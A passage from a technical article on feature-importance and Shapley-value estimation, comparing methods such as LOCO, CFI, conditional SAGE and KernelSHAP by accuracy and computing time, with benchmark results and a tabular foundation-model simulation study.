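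A DNF rule outputs 1 when at least one of its conditions is true. Unlike in a disjoint DNF, several conditions can be true at once. Given such a rule, the proof adds a new feature, $x$, as an alternative condition, so the output is always 1 when $x = 1$. The score of $x$ is zero if the original rule was already true for every input, and positive otherwise. If the true score is zero, an estimate within 10% of it must also be exactly zero. The algorithm would therefore have to detect whether the original rule has any exception (an input for which it outputs 0), which is NP-hard. If a rule with 30 features has a single exception, the score of $x$ can be as small as $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$. An estimate of zero would then have an absolute error of only $1.5 \times 10^{-11}$ but a relative error of 100%.

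Arenas and colleagues extend the result to rules whose conditions require at most two features to be present, for which finding an exception is trivial. They also prove that no polynomial-time algorithm, even a randomised one, can always decide which of two features has the higher score. Sampling can still rank features whose scores are far enough apart, but it may fail when scores are nearly tied.

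## Accuracy against computing time

The computing time for an importance score depends mainly on how many models the analyst has to fit and how many coalitions need a value. The table gives these counts for $d$ features.

| Method | What it estimates | Work | 10 features | 20 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | Accuracy lost by training without the feature | $d$ refits of the predictor | 10 | 20 |
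| CFI | Rise in a fixed model's error when a plausible value replaces the real one | $d$ conditional models, no refit | 10 | 20 |
| Conditional Shapley value | A feature's share of one prediction | up to $2^d$ conditional expectations | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Conditional SAGE | A feature's share of the total reduction in error | up to $2^d$ conditional expectations in each row | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
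| d-SAGE | Conditional SAGE, with some terms set to zero | one graph fit, plus the terms that the graph leaves | depends on the graph | depends on the graph |
| L-Shapley on a sequence, $k = 2$ | Approximate Shapley value from nearby features | $16d$ coalition values, with the graph given | 160 | 320 |
| CID | Permutation importance with shared credit added back | one graph fit, plus about 100 multiplications per row and feature (ten bins) | 1,000 per row | 2,000 per row |

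A LOCO refit takes about as long as the original training, while a conditional model for CFI can often be a simple regression that takes less time to fit. Estimating conditional expectations also multiplies the number of predictions. Explaining 250 predictions with 250 conditional draws per coalition takes about 64 million predictions with ten features and 66 billion with 20. CFI with 1,000 test rows and 20 draws per row takes 200,000 predictions with ten features and 400,000 with 20.

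### Which errors more computation reduces

More computing time reliably reduces sampling error. Scores vary slightly between runs when an analyst evaluates a random subset of coalitions or averages a limited number of conditional draws. Quadrupling the sample roughly halves this variation.

Evaluating more coalitions does not remove errors in the conditional model. In the example with a correlation of 0.9 and $f(x) = x_1$, the conditional Shapley values at the point (1, 1) are 0.55 and 0.45. If the sampler predicts $X_1$ as $0.8x_2$ instead of $0.9x_2$, they become 0.6 and 0.4, even though the calculation includes all four coalitions. A more flexible conditional model or more careful tuning may help but takes more computing time, and the number of training rows limits the improvement.

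A poorly fitted predictor is a source of error only if the analyst wants to learn about the data. Someone auditing a model wants that model's scores, even if it fits poorly. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen split the gap between a score and its true population value into model error, which comes from the learning procedure and its limited training data, and estimation error, which comes from the limited evaluation data and numerical approximation. More conditional draws reduce only the estimation error.

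Methods that rely on a graph can also fail because the graph is wrong, and more computing time rarely helps. In the d-SAGE simulations, learning a graph took less than a minute, and the dense graphs were hard to learn because this required more rows of data.

### The benchmark by Olsen and colleagues

The reference point for conditional Shapley values is the comparison by Olsen and colleagues, which a journal published in 2024. It covers six classes of estimator:

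- marginal draws, which ignore dependence;
- weighted averages over similar training rows;
- parametric estimators, which assume a distribution such as the normal or a Gaussian copula;
- generative estimators, including conditional inference trees and a variational autoencoder;
- separate regressions, one for each coalition;
- a single surrogate regression for all coalitions.

Olsen and colleagues simulated eight normally distributed features. Neighbouring features had a correlation of 0, 0.3, 0.5 or 0.9, and the correlation fell with distance. The targets ranged from a linear function to functions with curved effects and interactions. They trained models on 1,000 rows, explained 250 predictions and measured the average distance between the estimated and true Shapley values.

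When the features were independent, marginal draws did well, and conditional inference trees were often slightly better. When the features were correlated, the parametric estimators were the most accurate in most settings, because their assumption was true or nearly true. The generative estimators usually came next at correlations of 0.3 and 0.5, but at 0.9 they were less accurate than separate projection pursuit regressions, which add up smooth curves fitted to weighted sums of the features. Separate linear regressions were the best estimator for a linear model but did badly when the model included interactions.

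The advantage of parametric estimators depends on assuming the right distribution. When Olsen and colleagues repeated the experiments with skewed, heavy-tailed features from a Burr distribution, the estimator that assumed a Burr distribution was the most accurate, the autoencoder was generally second, and the estimator that assumed a normal distribution did worse. The amount of training data mattered less. Marginal draws ranked higher with 100 training rows and lower with 5,000 or more, but the order was otherwise nearly the same.

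The table shows processor times for a model with curved effects and two interactions, at a correlation of 0.5:

| Estimator | Training | Explaining 250 predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 5 seconds | 36 minutes |
| Normal distribution | under 0.1 seconds | 37 minutes |
| Conditional inference trees | 3 seconds | 14 minutes |
| Autoencoder | 56 seconds | 38 minutes |
| Separate projection pursuit | 99 seconds | 0.3 seconds |
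| Separate random forests | 59 minutes | 5 seconds |
| Single neural network | 7.5 hours | 2 seconds |

Estimators that draw samples are slow to explain predictions because they call the model so often. In this test, most of them needed $250 \times 250 \times 254$, or about 16 million, predictions, which took the model 35 minutes. A linear model makes that many predictions in three seconds, which would cut the normal estimator's total time to about a minute and a half. Regression estimators call the model only once per training row. They do their heavy computing in advance, so they suit a service that must explain each prediction as it is made.

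True Shapley values are unknown for real data, so Olsen and colleagues used the error measure of Frye and colleagues. It ranks estimators but doesn't show how close the best one is to perfect, and errors in different coalitions may cancel in the final scores. In the simulations, however, it ranked the estimators in nearly the same order as the true error did. Each cell in the next table gives the error and the processor time. For the two regression classes, the table shows the most accurate version, or the fastest if several tied.

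| Estimator | Abalone (7 features) | Diabetes (10) | Wine (11) | Adult income (14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal draws | 8.68, 1 minute | 0.196, 38 seconds | 0.145, 4 hours | 0.041, 1 hour |
| Similar rows | 1.54, 4 minutes | 0.143, 15 seconds | 0.088, 3 hours | – |
| Gaussian copula | 1.22, 15 minutes | 0.127, 11 minutes | 0.107, 5 hours | – |
| Autoencoder | 1.18, 3 hours | 0.128, 22 minutes | 0.093, 6 hours | 0.027, 6 days |
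| Separate regressions | 1.17, 2 minutes | 0.126, 2 seconds | 0.071, 9 hours | 0.026, 35 days |
| Single surrogate | 1.17, 4 days | 0.135, 1.5 hours | 0.085, 40 hours | 0.045, 3 days |

Separate regressions had the lowest error, or tied for it, in every column when they resembled the model being explained. In several cases, longer computing time improved accuracy little. On the abalone data, a neural network trained for four days was only as accurate as projection pursuit regressions that took two minutes.

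The income data have 14 features, so there are 16,382 coalitions to estimate. A surrogate trained on every combination of row and coalition would need a table of 491 million rows, which did not fit in memory. Tuning took much of the computing time. Tuned random forests took 98 days of processor time and had an error of 0.027, while smaller forests with default settings took about 13 hours and had an error of 0.028.

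In 2023, training a separate neural network for every coalition was impractical. Olsen and Christensen have since avoided this training by using TabPFN. In one of the benchmark's hardest simulations, TabPFN beat the generative estimators at correlations of 0.5 and 0.9, but it did not outperform the normal estimators there or the tree regressions on the wine and income data. For linear models, the faster formulas in *Fast approximate estimation of conditional Shapley values when using a linear explainer* (2025) closely matched sampling-based estimates on 11 of the income features.

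No estimator is the best choice everywhere. *shapr* (2025) therefore recommends trying several and comparing their errors, which the R and Python package shapr computes automatically.

### Evaluating fewer coalitions

Every entry in the benchmark used all the coalitions. KernelSHAP makes larger problems feasible by using a sample. It relies on the fact that the Shapley values are the coefficients of a weighted regression with one row per coalition. They minimise

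$$\sum_S k(|S|)\Big(\phi_0 + \sum_{j \in S}\phi_j - v(S)\Big)^2, \qquad k(s) = \frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{s}\,s\,(d-s)}.$$

The weights are largest for very small and very large coalitions. With ten features, a coalition of one feature has 70 times the weight of a coalition of five. The empty and full coalitions have infinite weight, which makes the scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

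The basic version draws coalitions with probabilities proportional to these weights until it has enough different ones. It then fits the regression, weighting each coalition by the number of times it came up. These counts are partly random, so two coalitions of the same size can get different weights. *Improving the Weighting Strategy in KernelSHAP* (Olsen and Jullum, 2025) describes two changes that reduce this noise.

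**Paired sampling**, an established technique, adds the complement of every coalition drawn, meaning the features that the coalition leaves out. Each feature then appears in exactly half of the sampled coalitions.

**Corrected weights** replace the random count with its expected value, given that the coalition came up at least once. If $p_S$ is the probability of drawing $S$ and $L$ is the number of draws, the weight is proportional to

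$$\frac{p_S}{1-(1-p_S)^L}.$$

With ten features and 100 draws, a one-feature coalition that enters the sample is drawn 2.28 times on average, and a five-feature coalition that enters is drawn 1.01 times. Their weights should therefore differ by a factor of about 2.2. Using the original factor of 70 would favour one-feature coalitions twice, because they are also much more likely to enter the sample.

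If the budget is large enough, the Python library SHAP includes every coalition of the smallest and largest sizes and samples only from the rest. With ten features, a budget of 52 coalitions is enough to include all those with one or nine features, and a budget of 268 adds those with two or eight. Olsen and Jullum found that version 0.46.0 did not pair coalitions containing exactly half of the features. They corrected this and added their weights.

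To isolate the sampling error, they computed the coalition values once and used them for every version. The improved version reached the same accuracy with 50% to 95% fewer coalitions than basic sampling, 25% to 50% fewer than paired sampling and 5% to 50% fewer than the SHAP library. Running time falls by about the same share, since estimating the coalition values takes most of the time. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) reports that this step also takes most of the running time on three other benchmarks.

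The number of coalitions needed still grows with the number of features. For a boosted-tree model with ten features, the improved version needed 100 to 500 of the 1,024 coalitions to reach what Olsen and Jullum considered satisfactory accuracy. For a linear model with 20 features, it needed between 2,000 and 300,000 of about a million, and more when the features were more strongly dependent. Their standard is somewhat strict because they judged the errors against an average score that is smaller than the typical score. They calculated this average by dividing the distance between the prediction and the mean by the number of features, and positive and negative scores cancel in that distance.

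*ShapleyOG* (2026) extends such tests to 15 problems with 13 to 111 features or other players, comparing a new estimator with KernelSHAP and five others. The new estimator first evaluates the empty and full coalitions, every single player and every coalition missing one player, which makes 224 coalitions for 111 players. It uses the results to choose further coalitions. The paper measures accuracy as the distance from each problem's exact Shapley values, which does not capture errors in a conditional model.

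### Whether tabular foundation models recover importance

TabPFN can also serve as the predictor. In a simulation study from November 2026, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen tested whether importance scores from two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, are more accurate than those from three kinds of boosted trees and a linear elastic net.

The simulations covered 48 scenarios, combining two sample sizes (200 and 1,000 rows), two feature counts (10 and 50), three correlations (0, 0.5 and 0.9) and four kinds of target (linear, threshold, curved, and products of features). Each scenario had 50 simulated datasets. With 50 features, ten signals determined the target. Five were averages of two correlated features, and each of the other five had a correlated feature that was not used to compute the target. The remaining 30 features were irrelevant.

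All the features were normally distributed, so Yasenov and Adams-Cohen could calculate the true scores exactly. They then selected the k top-ranked features, where k is the number of features with a positive true score. The table shows the average share of selected features that were correct.

| Predictor | Feature on its own, curved target | LOCO, curved target | LOCO, products | Conditional SAGE, products (10 features) |
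|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3 | 0.942 | 0.896 | 0.819 | 0.956 |
| TabICLv2 | 0.912 | 0.912 | 0.815 | 0.948 |
| CatBoost | 0.845 | 0.908 | 0.829 | 0.953 |
| LightGBM | 0.830 | 0.907 | 0.805 | 0.923 |
| XGBoost | 0.774 | 0.903 | 0.789 | 0.889 |
| Elastic net | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.365 | 0.362 |

The foundation models were clearly better than the boosted trees only at scoring each feature by itself. Part of that lead may come from the boosted trees reusing settings tuned on all the features, which could make a single-feature model overfit. For LOCO, the foundation models ranked the features and estimated their scores more accurately, but they were no better at finding the right features. The SAGE results were similar for the foundation models and the best boosted trees.

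The foundation models did worst relative to the trees with 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and products of features. In this scenario, LOCO found about 67% of the relevant features with TabPFN-3 and 57% with TabICLv2, against an average of 75% with the boosted trees. The scenario is hard for every model partly because ten of the 15 relevant features belong to near-identical pairs, and the true increase in error from dropping one of a pair is less than 1% of the target's variance. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen did not measure model error and estimation error separately, so the study does not show why the foundation models fell behind the trees.

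Computing time also limited the study. With 50 features and 1,000 rows, LOCO took 51 fits per dataset. With 200 rows, Yasenov and Adams-Cohen skipped 20 of the 30 irrelevant features, which left 31 fits. Conditional SAGE required too much computation with 50 features at either sample size, even though the simulation supplied the true conditional distribution, which an analyst with real data would have to estimate.

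### Few features, many features and sparse graphs

With about ten features, an analyst can evaluate every coalition and avoid sampling error. The choice of conditional model then matters most. The benchmark suggests starting with a fast regression that resembles the model being explained and switching to a slower estimator only if its error is lower. On the diabetes data, that would have meant stopping after two seconds. The normal or copula estimator is a good alternative if the features fit its assumption. LOCO and CFI need only ten extra models each, so including them adds little computing time.

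With 50 features, calculating every coalition is impossible. LOCO needs only 50 refits of the predictor and CFI only 50 conditional models, so CFI is the better choice when the predictor is slow to train. The main options for Shapley values are to score groups of related features, since ten groups give only 1,024 coalitions, or to sample coalitions with pairing and corrected weights. In the benchmark, each projection pursuit regression took about 0.4 seconds, so 2,000 sampled coalitions would take around 13 minutes, and longer with larger coalitions or more rows. For high dimensions, Olsen and colleagues suggest one model that covers all coalitions, such as the autoencoder, but expect accuracy to fall.

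The sparser the dependence graph, the more computing time d-SAGE saves. At the rates found in the d-SAGE simulations with 50 variables, a calculation that would take 12 hours without the graph would take about half an hour with two connections per variable and almost nine hours with four. CID, at 19 seconds per cycle on 50 proteins, is far faster than SAGE, but it estimates a different quantity and cannot replace it. Before relying on d-SAGE, an analyst can estimate some of the skipped terms, as Luther and colleagues advise. Values well away from zero would mean that the graph is missing a connection or that the model is far from the best predictor.
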